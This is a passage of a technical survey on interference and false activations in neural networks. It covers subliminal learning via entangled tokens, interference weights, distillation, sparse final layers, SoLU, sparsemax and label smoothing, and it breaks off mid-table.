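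Zur and others proposed in 2025 that effects of this kind explain subliminal learning. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls and have it write lists of numbers. They then train a "student" model, usually a copy of the same original, on the numbers alone, and the student may then name the owl as its favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the hypothesis as "entangled tokens", meaning that promoting one token unavoidably promotes other, unrelated ones. A preference for "owl" would make certain numbers slightly more common in the teacher's lists, and learning to produce those numbers would raise the student's probability of producing "owl".

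Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, tested a simpler version. He trained a teacher to favour a single token, such as "seven", and then trained a student to match the teacher's probabilities on random text. The loss left out the favoured token, so the student learned only from the teacher's probabilities for the other tokens. In Pythia-410M, the student's average probability for the favoured token on new prompts still rose from about 0.00007 to about 0.5.

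Madl compared each other token's rise in logit with the cosine between its output vector and the vector for "seven". The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.44, and the Pearson correlation was 0.56. He calls this suggestive rather than decisive. The correlations are not higher partly because the student's representation did not move exactly along the vector for "seven". It moved along a different single direction, and the dot products of that direction with the output vectors account for 99.5% of the variation in the logit changes. The changes therefore follow the fixed geometry of the final layer very closely, but the cosine with "seven" captures only part of it.

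Changing the geometry gave stronger evidence. When Madl made the vector for the favoured token perpendicular to those of its closest neighbours, the token's probability fell from about 0.5 to below 0.001. Making the vector perpendicular to the same number of random directions had no effect. Removing the neighbours' components also shortens the vector, which could lower the logit by itself, so in a further test he left the vectors unchanged and removed neighbours from the student's loss.

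| Neighbours removed from the loss | Probability of the favoured token |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.03 |

Removing equally common tokens at random left the probability at 0.49, so the effect in this experiment comes from the neighbours. But the neighbours are related to the original token in meaning. For "seven", the tokens that rose most were other number words such as "eight", "nine" and "six", and for "owl" they included "eagle". Madl attributes the alignment to the shortage of dimensions, yet related words would have similar vectors in a wide model too, as cats and dogs do in an image classifier. His results show that overlap passes probability from one token to another, but not that the bottleneck created the overlap.

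### Numbers and animals

The original hypothesis depends on links between tokens that have no obvious relation. Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, looked for such links in the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. He told each model that it loved a certain number, then measured how likely it was to name each of 18 animals as its favourite. For each animal, he correlated these likelihoods with the cosines between the animal's output vector and the output vectors of 1,110 numbers.

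The average correlation was 0.188 in the smaller model and 0.108 in the larger one, with a 95% confidence interval for the drop of 0.035 to 0.127. Some of this small correlation was not specific to the animal. After Velmurugan subtracted the correlation obtained with the other animals' vectors, 0.155 remained in the smaller model and 0.046 in the larger.

He also copied the representation at the point where the model answers from one number prompt into another, partway through the layers, and checked which prompt the final animal score followed. On a scale where 1 means the score fully followed the copied representation, the result halfway through the layers was 0.04 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The larger model therefore formed its answer earlier in its layers, while its output vectors predicted that answer less well. Fixed overlap in the final layer can explain only a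 small part of the link between numbers and animals in these models, and the experiment doesn't identify what explains the rest.

Velmurugan studied prompts, and training a student might work differently. He compared his measures with published results for students trained on 16 animals. The cosines correlated with the strength of the transfer at 0.56, but this was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. He also reports that Schrodi and others found that transfer during training does not require entanglement. They say the effect depends on a few places in the data where teachers with different preferences would have written different tokens.

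Nief and colleagues' own experiments also suggest that the final layer alone can't explain how a student picks up its teacher's preference. They trained students with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and learns a small correction whose rank the user chooses. In Qwen2.5-7B, a student trained on numbers from a teacher model that preferred wolves mentioned wolves in 21% of its answers at rank 8, 50% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256, compared with 9% before training. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead. It also disappeared when they left out the standard opening instruction that had accompanied the training examples, and the share then never exceeded about 13% at any rank. LoRA changed only the attention and feedforward layers in these experiments, so the output vectors for "wolf" and for the digits were the same at every rank and with every instruction.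 Overlap between these vectors may help to transmit the preference, but it cannot explain why the preference depends on the rank and the instruction.

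## Is the stray activation noise, or does it reflect real similarity?

When Madl's students learned to favour the word "seven", the scores of "eight", "nine" and "six" rose most. Where none of these words can come next, the higher scores are false activations, but they also reflect a real similarity, since all four are number words. The rise in the "ship" score for a photograph of a truck is similarly ambiguous when part of it comes from painted metal sides, which ships also have, and part from wheels, which they don't.

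Some researchers regard these scores as a by-product of crowding that an analyst should filter out, while others think they are part of what the network has learned. The two sides disagree partly because they have mostly studied different kinds of network.

### The case for noise

A trained network has no separate weight for each pair of features, but an analyst can calculate how strongly one feature affects another feature, or a class, by following the path between them through the layers. Researchers call this effective connection a "virtual weight". In the final layer, it is the sensitivity w_c · v_j, which can mix real evidence with the effect of overlap. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) use the term "interference weights" for connections that arise from overlap, and describe them as essentially noise.

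They give two definitions. One compares the observed weight U_ij with an ideal weight V_ij, the value that would give the lowest loss if every connection could be set independently:

interference weight = U_ij − V_ij

The other removes a single connection and measures the change in the loss:

ΔL_ij = loss without the connection − loss with it

By this definition, a connection is real if removing it raises the loss, and interference if removing it lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged.

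In the earlier ship example, the ship vector's sensitivities were 0.1 to wheels and 0.35 to metal sides. Without overlap, they would have been 0 and 0.4. If those are the ideal weights, the first definition gives interference of 0.1 for wheels and −0.05 for metal sides. The loss test instead treats each connection as a whole. The wheel connection is interference if the classifier does at least as well without it, and the entire 0.35 for metal sides is real if the classifier does worse without it.

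The definitions can also conflict over whether a connection is useful. Suppose wheels raise the reading of "hull" by 0.3 and windows lower it by 0.3, although both ideal weights are zero. If wheels and windows usually appear together, and rarely with a hull, the two errors cancel. Removing only the connection from windows would then raise the loss, so that connection would count as real under the loss test.

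### Why small connections are not always stray

Olah and colleagues started with the reconstruction network of Elhage and colleagues, using 100 features, 20 dimensions and features that are each active on 2% of inputs. Ideally, each feature would affect only its own reading, so 100 of the 10,000 virtual weights would be real and the other 9,900 would be zero. In 20 dimensions, those 9,900 cannot all be zero. If every direction has length 1, their typical size is at least 0.2, by the Welch bound.

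Olah and colleagues stopped training the toy network early to get a spread of weights that resembled one from a real language model. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and others had measured how strongly a feature for Hebrew text in a single-layer model affected the score of each output token. Olah and colleagues take the resemblance as a sign that real models have interference weights too.

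In this toy network, size alone separates real connections from stray ones fairly well, because the real weights are near 1 and the stray ones are much smaller. But in the language model, the feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, had real and stray connections of similar size. Discarding the small weights would therefore remove some real connections and keep some stray ones.

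To reproduce this, Olah and colleagues trained a second toy network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, to compute a random set of connections between features instead of copying each feature. About 200 of its 16,384 possible connections were real, with ideal strengths between 0 and 1, so the weak ones were hard to distinguish from interference. The researchers found no setting in which this pattern lasted until training fully converged.

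### Cheaper tests

Both definitions are impractical for a large model. Ten million features have 100 trillion pairs, and the loss test requires removing each connection in turn. Olah and colleagues therefore compared four quicker measures: the size of a weight, its average effect, its average effect weighted toward strongly active targets, and how often it has any effect. They treated a connection as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001, and checked how well each measure identified those connections.

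The quick measures looked much more promising when scored by how much their selected connections reduced the loss, rather than by how many real connections they found, because missing a weak real connection does little harm. But this score adds up the benefits of connections tested one at a time, which can be misleading when connections cancel or duplicate one another.

Another approach is to divide the weights into separate mechanisms. Shi and colleagues report that one such method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, recovers the known mechanisms of toy networks, including ones with superposition. Olah and colleagues question its assumption that the mechanisms add up to the network's weights. Suppose a network stores two features as h = f₁ − f₂ and has to double both. A single weight of 2 does this, and both features use the whole weight, so it isn't the sum of a separate part for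 each.

Olah and colleagues warn that these results are very preliminary and ask readers to treat them like something a colleague might present for a few minutes at a lab meeting. They also concede that calling interference weights useless is a simplification, because training slightly favors keeping some of them when features are not perfectly distinct.

### What a student network learns from wrong classes

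In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) treat the scores of wrong classes as knowledge. A classifier is very unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is far less likely to mistake it for a carrot. They used such differences in distillation, which trains a small network, the student, to match the probabilities of a large one, the teacher.

The wrong classes' probabilities are normally so close to zero that the differences between them would hardly affect the student's training. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide the logits of both networks by a temperature above 1 during this training. With the earlier logits of 12 for "truck" and 2.8 for "ship", raising the temperature from 1 to 4 increases the probability of "ship" from about 0.0001 to about 0.09.

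On the test set of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the teacher network made 67 errors, and a smaller network trained only on the correct labels made 146. When the same small network was also trained to match the teacher's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made 74.

In another experiment, the researchers left every picture of a 3 out of the student's training, so the student could learn about 3s only from the probability of "3" that the teacher gave to other digits. The student made 206 errors on the test set, 133 of them on its 1,010 3s. Most of the errors occurred because the student's bias for "3" was far too low. After the researchers raised that bias by 3.5, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s. They chose 3.5 because it gave the best result on the test set, but changing one bias cannot give a network information about the shape of a 3. The teacher's false activations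 for "3" must have depended on curves and strokes that real 3s also contain.

Students trained only on 7s and 8s had an error rate of 47.3% over all ten digits. A similar correction to the biases reduced it to 13.2%, a result that random scores for the eight missing digits could not have produced.

These experiments show that shared features carry information, but they provide little evidence about crowding, because the teacher had 1,200 units in its last hidden layer for only ten classes, enough to represent unrelated classes without overlap.

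Hinton and colleagues also acknowledge that some low scores may be noise, because ordinary training hardly constrains very negative logits. A high temperature makes the student match even these logits, while a moderate one lets it largely ignore them. Students with 300 or more units per layer did about equally well at any temperature above 8. Students with 30 units per layer did best at temperatures between 2.5 and 4, which the researchers take as strong evidence that ignoring very negative logits can help. Such a small student might also benefit from ignoring details that are correct but too fine for it to learn.

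Madl's student models likewise learned to favour "seven" without ever seeing the teacher's probability for it. The other tokens' probabilities reflected an arbitrary bias in the teacher rather than anything about the text. Wrong-class scores carry information about the network that produced them, but they are informative about the input only to the extent that the network has learned real similarities.

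### Interference that improves a reading

Hinton and colleagues' evidence concerns shared features, but Prieto and colleagues show that overlap caused by a shortage of dimensions can also be useful. In their word-list networks, a word's own signal can fall short of its full reading, and interference from related words can make up the difference.

For example, suppose a network has one dimension for two words that usually occur together. It gives each word the direction 0.71, so the squared length is 0.5, and so is the overlap:

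reading of word 1 = 0.5a₁ + 0.5a₂

The network gives word 1 and word 2 the same reading. When both words are present, the reading is 1, which is correct. When only word 1 is present, the reading is 0.5, so the network underestimates word 1 and has a false activation for word 2.

The overlap still gives a lower error on average. Suppose that, of the texts containing either word, 90% contain both, 5% contain only word 1, and 5% contain only word 2. The average squared error over these texts is then 0.05. If the network used its single dimension for word 1 alone, it would miss word 2 in the 95% of texts that contain it, and the average error would be 0.95.

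Weight decay favours this arrangement because it needs smaller weights. In the example, the squared lengths of the word directions add up to 1, whereas keeping each word's own signal at full strength would require two directions of length 1, for a total of 2. In general, the best linear network leaves m independent directions of the data unchanged and removes the rest. The matrix of overlaps, WᵀW, then has m eigenvalues equal to 1 and the others equal to 0. Its diagonal contains the squared lengths, and a matrix's diagonal has the same sum as its eigenvalues, so the squared lengths add up to only m.

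The trained networks behaved as this argument predicts. At 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and reappeared when the researchers added weight decay.

Prieto and colleagues also measured the benefit of interference for individual words. When the input contained only "Beatles", the network reconstructed almost nothing. In real texts, its reconstruction explained more than half of the variance in whether the word was present, because related words contributed to it. Interference improved the reconstruction in 81% of the texts that contained "Beatles", 81% of those that contained "Christmas", and 100% of those that contained "mbar", a unit of air pressure that occurs with words such as "barometric".

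These words are hand-picked examples, and most words still need filtering. In one network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout recovered the 522 most frequent words, but another 4,073 needed a nonlinear filter such as ReLU. Words that the network reconstructed poorly also formed meaningful clusters, so the fact that a word is grouped with related words doesn't show that the network can tell whether that word is present.

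### Which classes get confused

In image classifiers, the pattern of errors suggests that real similarity plays a large part. Hinton and colleagues looked at which classes tended to receive high probabilities together in a Google classifier with 15,000 labels. One group consisted of bridges, cable-stayed bridges, suspension bridges, viaducts and chimneys, and another consisted of car models.

Diao and colleagues compared four network designs on CIFAR-10. The networks recognised between 86.7% and 90.1% of cats and between 90.0% and 93.2% of dogs, but at least 94.3% of the pictures in every vehicle class. They mistook cats for dogs and dogs for cats. During training, the share of cats recognised often fell when the share of dogs recognised rose, and in the later stages the two curves were close to mirror images. This looks more like a shifting boundary between two similar classes than random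 noise.

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that different networks have trouble with the same classes. They recorded how far each class's accuracy was above or below the average and compared these patterns between network designs. The cosine similarities were above 0.93 on CIFAR-10, 0.83 on CIFAR-100 and 0.88 on ImageNet. Changing the training algorithm, the learning-rate schedule or the weight decay made little difference. On CIFAR-100, whose classes fall into 20 groups, most errors were between classes in the same group. For example, the network confused kinds of people with one another but hardly ever with reptiles.

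Benz and colleagues conjecture that similar features in the data explain at least part of the pattern. Giving cat pictures more weight in the loss did not solve the problem. A weight of 100 raised accuracy on cats from 83.7% to 97.0%, but overall accuracy fell from 92.9% to 60.9%, probably because the network labeled too many other pictures as cats.

These studies count only wrong final answers, and they don't identify the features that cause the confusion.

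### Sparse final layers

In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) traced confusion to individual units in the representation. They kept the earlier layers of a trained ResNet-50 fixed and fitted a new final layer with a penalty that sets most weights to exactly zero. On ImageNet, each class can then rely on only 20 to 30 of the 2,048 units. Accuracy fell from 74.03% to 72.24% on ImageNet, and from 83.30% to 77.40% on a set of ten kinds of scene.

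They then counted how many units each pair of classes shared. The network confused pairs with more shared units significantly more often. In a version of the network trained to resist adversarial attacks, piers and suspension bridges shared several units, and the network misclassified one as the other 16% of the time in one direction and 24% in the other.

Two classes can share a unit without sharing a property, because one unit may respond to several unrelated things. But the penalty makes useless connections unlikely, because a connection remains only if it lowers the training loss by more than the penalty it adds. The remaining connections are therefore close to what Olah and colleagues would call real, and they still contribute to errors.

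Over 30% of the sparse classifier's ImageNet errors, and 26% of the attack-resistant version's, could each be corrected by setting a single unit to zero. Wong and colleagues showed people the pictures from 1,330 of these errors in the attack-resistant version and asked which patterns they could see in them. Each pattern was an artificial image that strongly excites one unit. The participants did not know the true class or the network's answer.

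| Unit shown | People saw its pattern in the picture | People thought it matched better than the true class's main unit |
|---|---|---|
| Main unit behind the wrong answer | 70.7% | 60.1% |
| Random unit | 16.6% | 10.6% |

So most of these errors involved something that people could also see in the picture. In the other 30% or so, the unit may have responded because of interference, or the artificial image may have been too hard to interpret.

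### Useful on average, wrong for a particular picture

Wong and colleagues' results suggest that the disagreement arises mainly because a false activation occurs in a single picture, while noise and information are measured over a whole collection. The same connection can carry information across the collection and still raise the wrong score in most of the pictures where it is active.

Suppose a tenth of all pictures show ships, and painted metal sides are visible in 40% of ship pictures and 10% of the others. Metal sides are four times as common in ship pictures, so seeing them should raise the "ship" logit by ln 4, or about 1.4. The probability of a ship then rises from 10% to 31%. This increase is correct given the evidence, but it is a false activation in the 69% of these pictures that show no ship.

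Removing the connection between metal sides and "ship" would make the classifier worse. If metal sides were the only evidence, the average sigmoid loss for "ship" would rise from 0.299 to 0.325. But suppose wheels raise the "ship" logit only because their direction overlaps with that of hulls. If wheels are less common in pictures of ships than in other pictures, that connection pushes the score the wrong way on average, and removing it would improve the classifier.

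Whether a connection is useful also depends on the photographs being classified. In photographs from an inland motorway, metal sides never indicate a ship, so the connection that helped before can only do harm. Similarly, Prieto and colleagues note that interference in their networks matches the signal less well when words no longer occur together as they did in training.

The "December" and "Christmas" example shows that the cause of an overlap also doesn't tell us whether it is noise. The network shares dimensions between the words because it has too few to give each word its own, but training has produced an arrangement in which the resulting interference usually helps. Deciding whether a connection is noise therefore requires testing what it does, which can be done in three main ways.

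| Test | Expected if the connection is stray | Expected if it reflects real similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the connection | Average loss stays the same or falls | Average loss rises |
| Retrain from another random start | The connection changes | The connection returns |
| Change which features occur together | No matching change in the connection | The connection follows the data |

### Removing connections

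Removing a unit can distinguish noise from real similarity only if the effect is tested on many inputs. Wong and colleagues corrected an error by setting a unit to zero, which showed that the unit caused the error, but the same unit might be needed to classify other pictures correctly.

Connections also have to be considered together. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) ranks the virtual weights of Olah and colleagues' toy network by removing many at once, and reports that the network has a lower loss without its interference weights. This supports the view that stray activation is noise for a network whose features are independent by design.

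The evidence from image classifiers is less clear. When Wong and colleagues removed about 99% of the final layer's connections, accuracy fell by 1.8 percentage points, so most connections were not essential. But they refitted the remaining weights, which could have compensated for some of those removed. Sun and Li masked 70% of an ImageNet classifier's final weights without refitting. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points, but the classifier became better at rejecting unfamiliar pictures. As a group, the masked connections therefore carried some information about familiar classes but also made unfamiliar pictures harder to reject.

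### Retraining from another random start

Olah and colleagues trained their first toy network twice, with different starting weights and different samples of data, and compared each virtual weight between the two runs. The real weights were clearly positive in both, while the interference weights were unrelated between runs. After longer training, the real weights agreed perfectly, but the interference weights still disagreed, although they formed a more regular pattern. Two versions of the one-layer language model had shown a similar contrast, which was one reason to suspect interference.

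The overlaps between class vectors in image classifiers look like real similarity by this test, since they agreed closely across networks that Stevinson and colleagues trained from scratch. But geometry can also produce agreement. In a simplex, every pair of classes has the same overlap in every run, however unrelated the classes are, so agreement is evidence of similarity only if some pairs consistently overlap more than others.

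Disagreement between runs is limited evidence of noise, because a crowded network may keep one useful but minor feature in one run and a different one in the next. Each connection could be real in the network where it occurs.

### Changing what occurs together

Prieto and colleagues tested the role of co-occurrence by changing a word's context. When "Christmas" appears without any related words, its reading is only 0.2 instead of 1. A negative bias lowers the reading in this rare case, but it also suppresses most of the false activation in the common case where related words appear without "Christmas".

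Olah and colleagues instead changed the training data. They created two groups of 100 features, and each input activated two features from only one group. The connections between the groups varied more than those within each group, and some were strongly negative. The strongly negative connections match the data, since a feature from one group rules out the other group. But they may still be stray connections that training left in place because ReLU makes them harmless, so a connection that matches the data isn't necessarily useful.

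Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, propose a measure that combines overlap with co-occurrence. For two features i and j, their "effective interference" is

I_ij = ρ_ij π_ij M_ij

Here ρ_ij is the overlap of the two features' directions, π_ij is the share of inputs on which both features are active, and M_ij is the average product of their activations on those inputs. Two features with an overlap of 0.3 that are active together on 1% of inputs, with an average product of 4, give a value of 0.012. Two features with an overlap of 0.1 that are active together on 10% of inputs, with an average product of 1.2, give the same value. If two features are never active together, the value is zero, however large their overlap.

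Costa and Tolooshams call positive values constructive, because the two features' contributions reinforce each other in the reconstruction, and negative values destructive, because the contributions partly cancel. They warn that the sign alone does not show whether the interaction helps. The measure also misses the simplest kind of false activation, in which a truck raises the "ship" reading and a filter then sets the ship feature to zero, because the product of the two activations is then zero.

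Researchers trained several types of sparse autoencoder on the representations of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The most constrained type uses the same direction of length 1 to read and write each feature, and has no bias. Any overlap between two active features therefore distorts both readings, with nothing to correct it. As expected, these autoencoders mainly reduced the overlap between features that were active together. Types with a bias or separate reading directions kept more constructive interference. The amount of interference an analyst finds therefore depends on both the network and the tool used to extract the features.

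A more direct test would be to retrain an image classifier on pictures in which metal sides are equally common in every class, so that they provide no evidence for "ship" by themselves. If the "ship" logit still responded to metal sides, and the response varied between training runs, overlap would be the likely cause. The experiments that controlled co-occurrence during training used small networks and artificial data, so they cannot show how much false activation would remain in a photograph classifier retrained this way.

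## What reduces false activations, and at what cost?

In the earlier example, removing the connection between metal sides and "ship" made the classifier worse, while removing the one between wheels and "ship" would improve it. Most remedies can't separate helpful connections from harmful ones, so they tend to either leave some false activations or remove real evidence along with the false activations.

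### Greater width

The typical interference between unrelated directions is proportional to 1/√m, where m is the width of the representation, so halving it takes four times the width. Going from 512 to 2,048 dimensions increases the final layer of a 1,000-class classifier from about 0.5 million to 2 million weights. A layer that maps one representation to another of the same width grows sixteenfold, from 0.26 million to 4.2 million. The extra width does not reduce false activations caused by features that classes share.

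The benefit also depends on what one measures, since widening Stevinson and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks made them more accurate but hardly helped against attacks.

The extra dimensions have to come early enough in the network. Inserting a linear layer A just before the final layer does not help, because w · (Ah) = (Aᵀw) · h, which is an ordinary class vector applied to the old representation. Dubovik and colleagues widen the output of a fixed network with a linear step and then apply a nonlinear one. For each new channel, they take the strongest positive response anywhere in the picture and subtract the size of the strongest negative one. They wanted more learned visual patterns per class and did not test whether the extra channels reduce interference.

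### Penalties on overlap

A cheaper idea is to keep the width and add a penalty to the training loss, for example

λ Σ_{c≠d} max(0, ŵ_c · ŵ_d)²

Here ŵ_c is the class vector rescaled to length 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The maximum excludes negative overlaps from the penalty because they do less harm. With up to 2m classes, this penalty can in principle reach zero. Penalising overlaps of both signs is less effective when there are more classes than dimensions, because the Welch bound puts a lower limit on the average overlap.

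The penalty acts on class vectors, but leaks also depend on feature directions. Suppose the vectors for "truck" and "ship" are perpendicular, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the wheel direction is (0.95, 0.31). A wheel feature at strength 3 still adds 3 × 0.31 = 0.93 to the ship logit.

A penalty can also push apart classes that share real evidence. When Jiang and colleagues forced cats and dogs to opposite corners in an experiment with four classes, accuracy fell by about two percentage points. The clearest benefit comes from Madl's language models, where making one token's vector perpendicular to its closest neighbours almost stopped the leak he was studying. But he changed only one vector, and a penalty on all pairs could behave differently. Dubovik and colleagues mention two earlier image classifiers, TesNet and Deformable ProtoPNet, that build orthogonality into their learned patterns to make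 them more distinct, though this does not necessarily lower the scores of absent classes.

### An activation function that suppresses weak signals

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to discourage superposition inside language models by changing the activation function. Their function, SoLU, multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax value:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

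Strong neurons therefore suppress weak ones. The inputs (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature on a single neuron, (4, 0, 0, 0), passes almost unchanged, but one spread evenly over four neurons, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. This creates pressure during training to give each feature its own neuron.

SoLU alone made models perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Adding layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard mean and spread, restored performance. The share of neurons for which people could quickly find a clear meaning still rose from 35% to 60%, though by less in the largest models. But the normalisation may have brought superposition back. If SoLU shrinks a whole vector because its features are spread out, the normalisation enlarges it again. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this is part of why performance recovered, and that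 SoLU hides some features while making others clearer.

In *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*, Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025) added SoLU followed by layer normalisation to the end of every block in small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Each block adds its output to its input. The researchers tried three types of block in the same overall network. An inverted bottleneck block increases the number of channels, filters each channel separately across the image, then reduces the number again. A ConvNeXt-like block filters before increasing the number of channels. A sandglass block filters at its full number of channels and has fewer in the middle.

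The loss of accuracy depended on both the block and its normalisation. Unlike batch normalisation, layer normalisation uses statistics from the current picture alone.

| Block | Accuracy lost with batch normalisation | Accuracy lost with layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted bottleneck | nearly 50% | 17% |
| Sandglass | 42% | 4% |
| ConvNeXt-like | 6% | about 1% |

Hollard and colleagues conclude that the networks that lost the most had depended on interference, and that small networks scale better without it. They recommend filtering at the block's input width and using layer normalisation. A block they designed this way scaled better on ImageNet than two standard designs with inverted bottlenecks, but it is slow because it rearranges channels many times.

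### Does the SoLU test measure interference?

An unsuitable activation function could explain the results at least as well as dependence on interference. SoLU is very sensitive to the scale of its inputs. For inputs of 4 and 1, the first output is about 80 times the second, but for inputs of 0.4 and 0.1, it is only 5.4 times as large. Normalisation changes this scale, so swapping one kind for the other could make SoLU far more disruptive without changing how features overlap. All three block types also normally end in a linear step, where the experiment introduced strong competition between channels in 18 consecutive blocks.

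The researchers measured how similar the channels' response maps were, but the results don't clearly separate the two explanations. Before SoLU was added, the maps were mostly close to orthogonal in MobileNetV3, a network with inverted bottlenecks, and mostly orthogonal in ConvNeXt. Yet adding SoLU cut MobileNetV3's accuracy by about half and hardly changed ConvNeXt's. It also made the maps in MobileNetV3 more alike, although it was meant to reduce interference. In addition, the measurements compare channels rather than features, and one channel can mix several features.

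Adding the layer normalisation without SoLU would be a useful control. A better test would use artificial pictures with known features and record the logits of absent classes, which accuracy does not measure. Without such a test, the large drops are weak evidence about interference, and the small drops do not prove that ConvNeXt has none.

DICE masks connections and ReAct caps activations, but both mainly help to reject unfamiliar inputs. Adversarial training also changes the representation, but it can either increase or reduce superposition.

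### Exact zeros at the output

Softmax gives every class some probability, however low its logit. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, proposed a replacement that can give exactly zero. Sparsemax chooses the list of probabilities closest to the list of logits:

minimise Σ_c (p_c − z_c)², with every p_c ≥ 0 and Σ_c p_c = 1

Suppose the logits are 1.5 for "truck", 0.9 for "ship" and 0.2 for "cat". The difference p_c − z_c must be the same for every class with a positive probability, because otherwise moving a little probability from one such class to another would reduce the total distance. Each positive probability is therefore the logit minus a common threshold τ, and any class whose logit is below τ gets zero.

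If all three classes had positive probabilities, their sum would be 2.6 − 3τ = 1, so τ would be 0.53. The probability of "cat" would then be 0.2 − 0.53 = −0.33, but probabilities can't be negative. Without "cat", the sum is 2.4 − 2τ = 1, so τ is 0.7. The probabilities are then 0.8 for "truck" and 0.2 for "ship". The logit of "cat" is below 0.7, so its probability is zero.

Entmax is a family of functions that lie between softmax and sparsemax. *EntmaxKV* (2026) gives the formula, where [x]₊ means x if it is positive and zero otherwise:

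p_c = [(α − 1)z_c − τ]₊^(1/(α − 1))

α-entmax approaches softmax as α approaches 1, and it is sparsemax at α = 2. At α = 1.5, the threshold for the three logits is −0.08.

| Function | Truck | Ship | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Entmax, α = 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Sparsemax | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |

Sparsemax gives a class probability 1 if its logit is at least 1 higher than every other, so small probabilities on many wrong classes no longer add up. In the earlier example with 1,000 classes, stray logits lowered the correct class's softmax probability to 0.75, but with sparsemax it would typically be 1. A million pictures in which "ship" trails by 8.1 logits would add nothing to a count of ships, whereas softmax added about 300.

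Sparsemax can also give a wrong class a probability of 1 even when softmax gives that class a much lower probability. When classes 2 and 5 of the pentagon appear together, softmax gives the absent class 1 a probability of 0.615. Sparsemax gives class 1 a probability of 1 and classes 2 and 5 a probability of 0, because class 1's logit is more than 1 above theirs.

Whether a class gets zero probability also depends on the scale of the logits. Dividing the three logits in the example by a temperature of 3 gives probabilities of 0.54, 0.34 and 0.11, with no zeros. *Sparse Activations as Conformal Predictors* (2025) uses the temperature to control how many classes keep a positive probability.

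### What training with sparsemax leaves behind

Cross-entropy doesn't work with exact zeros, because it is infinite when the true class has a probability of zero. Martins and Astudillo therefore designed the sparsemax loss, whose gradient has the same form, p_c − y_c. Once the true class's logit leads every other logit by at least 1, this gradient is zero for every class. In the earlier example with logits of 12 for "truck" and 2.8 for "ship", cross-entropy still pushes the ship logit down very slightly, but the sparsemax loss does not. Sparsemax can therefore set a wrong class's probability to zero without reducing the false activation behind it.

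The loss that Dubovik and colleagues use with their sigmoids has a similar gap. It subtracts a margin, typically between 0.05 and 0.2, from each wrong class's probability and sets negative results to zero, so that the many absent classes don't dominate training. At a margin of 0.05, a wrong class with a probability of 0.04 gets no correction. If all 999 absent classes had that probability, the expected number of objects would be about 40 too high.

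Martins and Astudillo compared sparsemax with softmax and separate sigmoids on five datasets in which an item can have several labels. They measured F1, which combines the share of reported labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the classifier reports. They averaged it once over all decisions and once over labels. Sparsemax scored highest in four of the ten comparisons, and the other two methods in three each. On recordings of birds, sparsemax had an F1 of 39.1 averaged over labels, compared with 37.1 for softmax and 33.8 for sigmoids. On news articles, sigmoids scored 81.2 over all decisions and sparsemax scored 80.0. The classifiers were linear, not deep networks. Sparsemax also has to sort or select logits to compute its threshold, which suits graphics processors less well than computing softmax.

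Recent work has mostly moved these functions inside the network. *EntmaxKV* and *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) use entmax for attention, where a language model decides how much weight to give each earlier token. *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) tests entmax and sparsemax in the part of a model that sends each token to a few specialised subnetworks, called experts. With two experts selected per token, both models dropped some of the selected experts early in training. The entmax model later returned to using almost exactly two, while the sparsemax model settled at an average of 1.93, so training can undo much of the sparsity these functions allow.

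*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) proposes choosing a language model's next token with sparsemax instead of truncation sampling with a fixed cutoff. Without rescaling, sparsemax would remove every token whose logit is at least 1 below the highest. In a model trained with softmax, this would remove every token with less than about 37% of the top token's probability, including many good ones.

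### Label smoothing

Label smoothing changes the targets of training instead of the output function. It takes a small share α of the target probability from the true class and spreads it equally over all K classes. The gradient for a logit becomes

∂L/∂z_c = p_c − (1 − α)y_c − α/K

With label smoothing, the gradient of the loss with respect to a wrong class's logit is p_c − α/K. Training therefore lowers the logit only while the class's probability is above α/K, and raises it when the probability is below. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the target for each wrong class is 0.01. If "ship" has a probability of 0.0001 on a truck photograph, the gradient is −0.0099, so training raises the "ship" logit.

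With label smoothing, the loss is lowest when the true class's logit exceeds every other logit by the same amount, which is 4.5 for ten classes and 9.1 for a thousand. Label smoothing therefore evens out the wrong-class logits on the training pictures, but it doesn't drive them to zero. It also removes the kind of differences between those logits that Hinton and colleagues' student networks learned from.

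In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) found that label smoothing can harm systems that reject uncertain answers. They trained ImageNet classifiers that differed only in the smoothing strength, α. Smoothing slightly improved accuracy when the classifier had to answer every time. But when they allowed only 1% of accepted answers to be wrong, the smoothed classifiers could accept almost no answers. In a harder test, they mixed photographs with sketches of the same classes and accepted the most confident tenth, or 9,088 pictures.

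| α | Wrong answers on photographs | Wrong answers on sketches |
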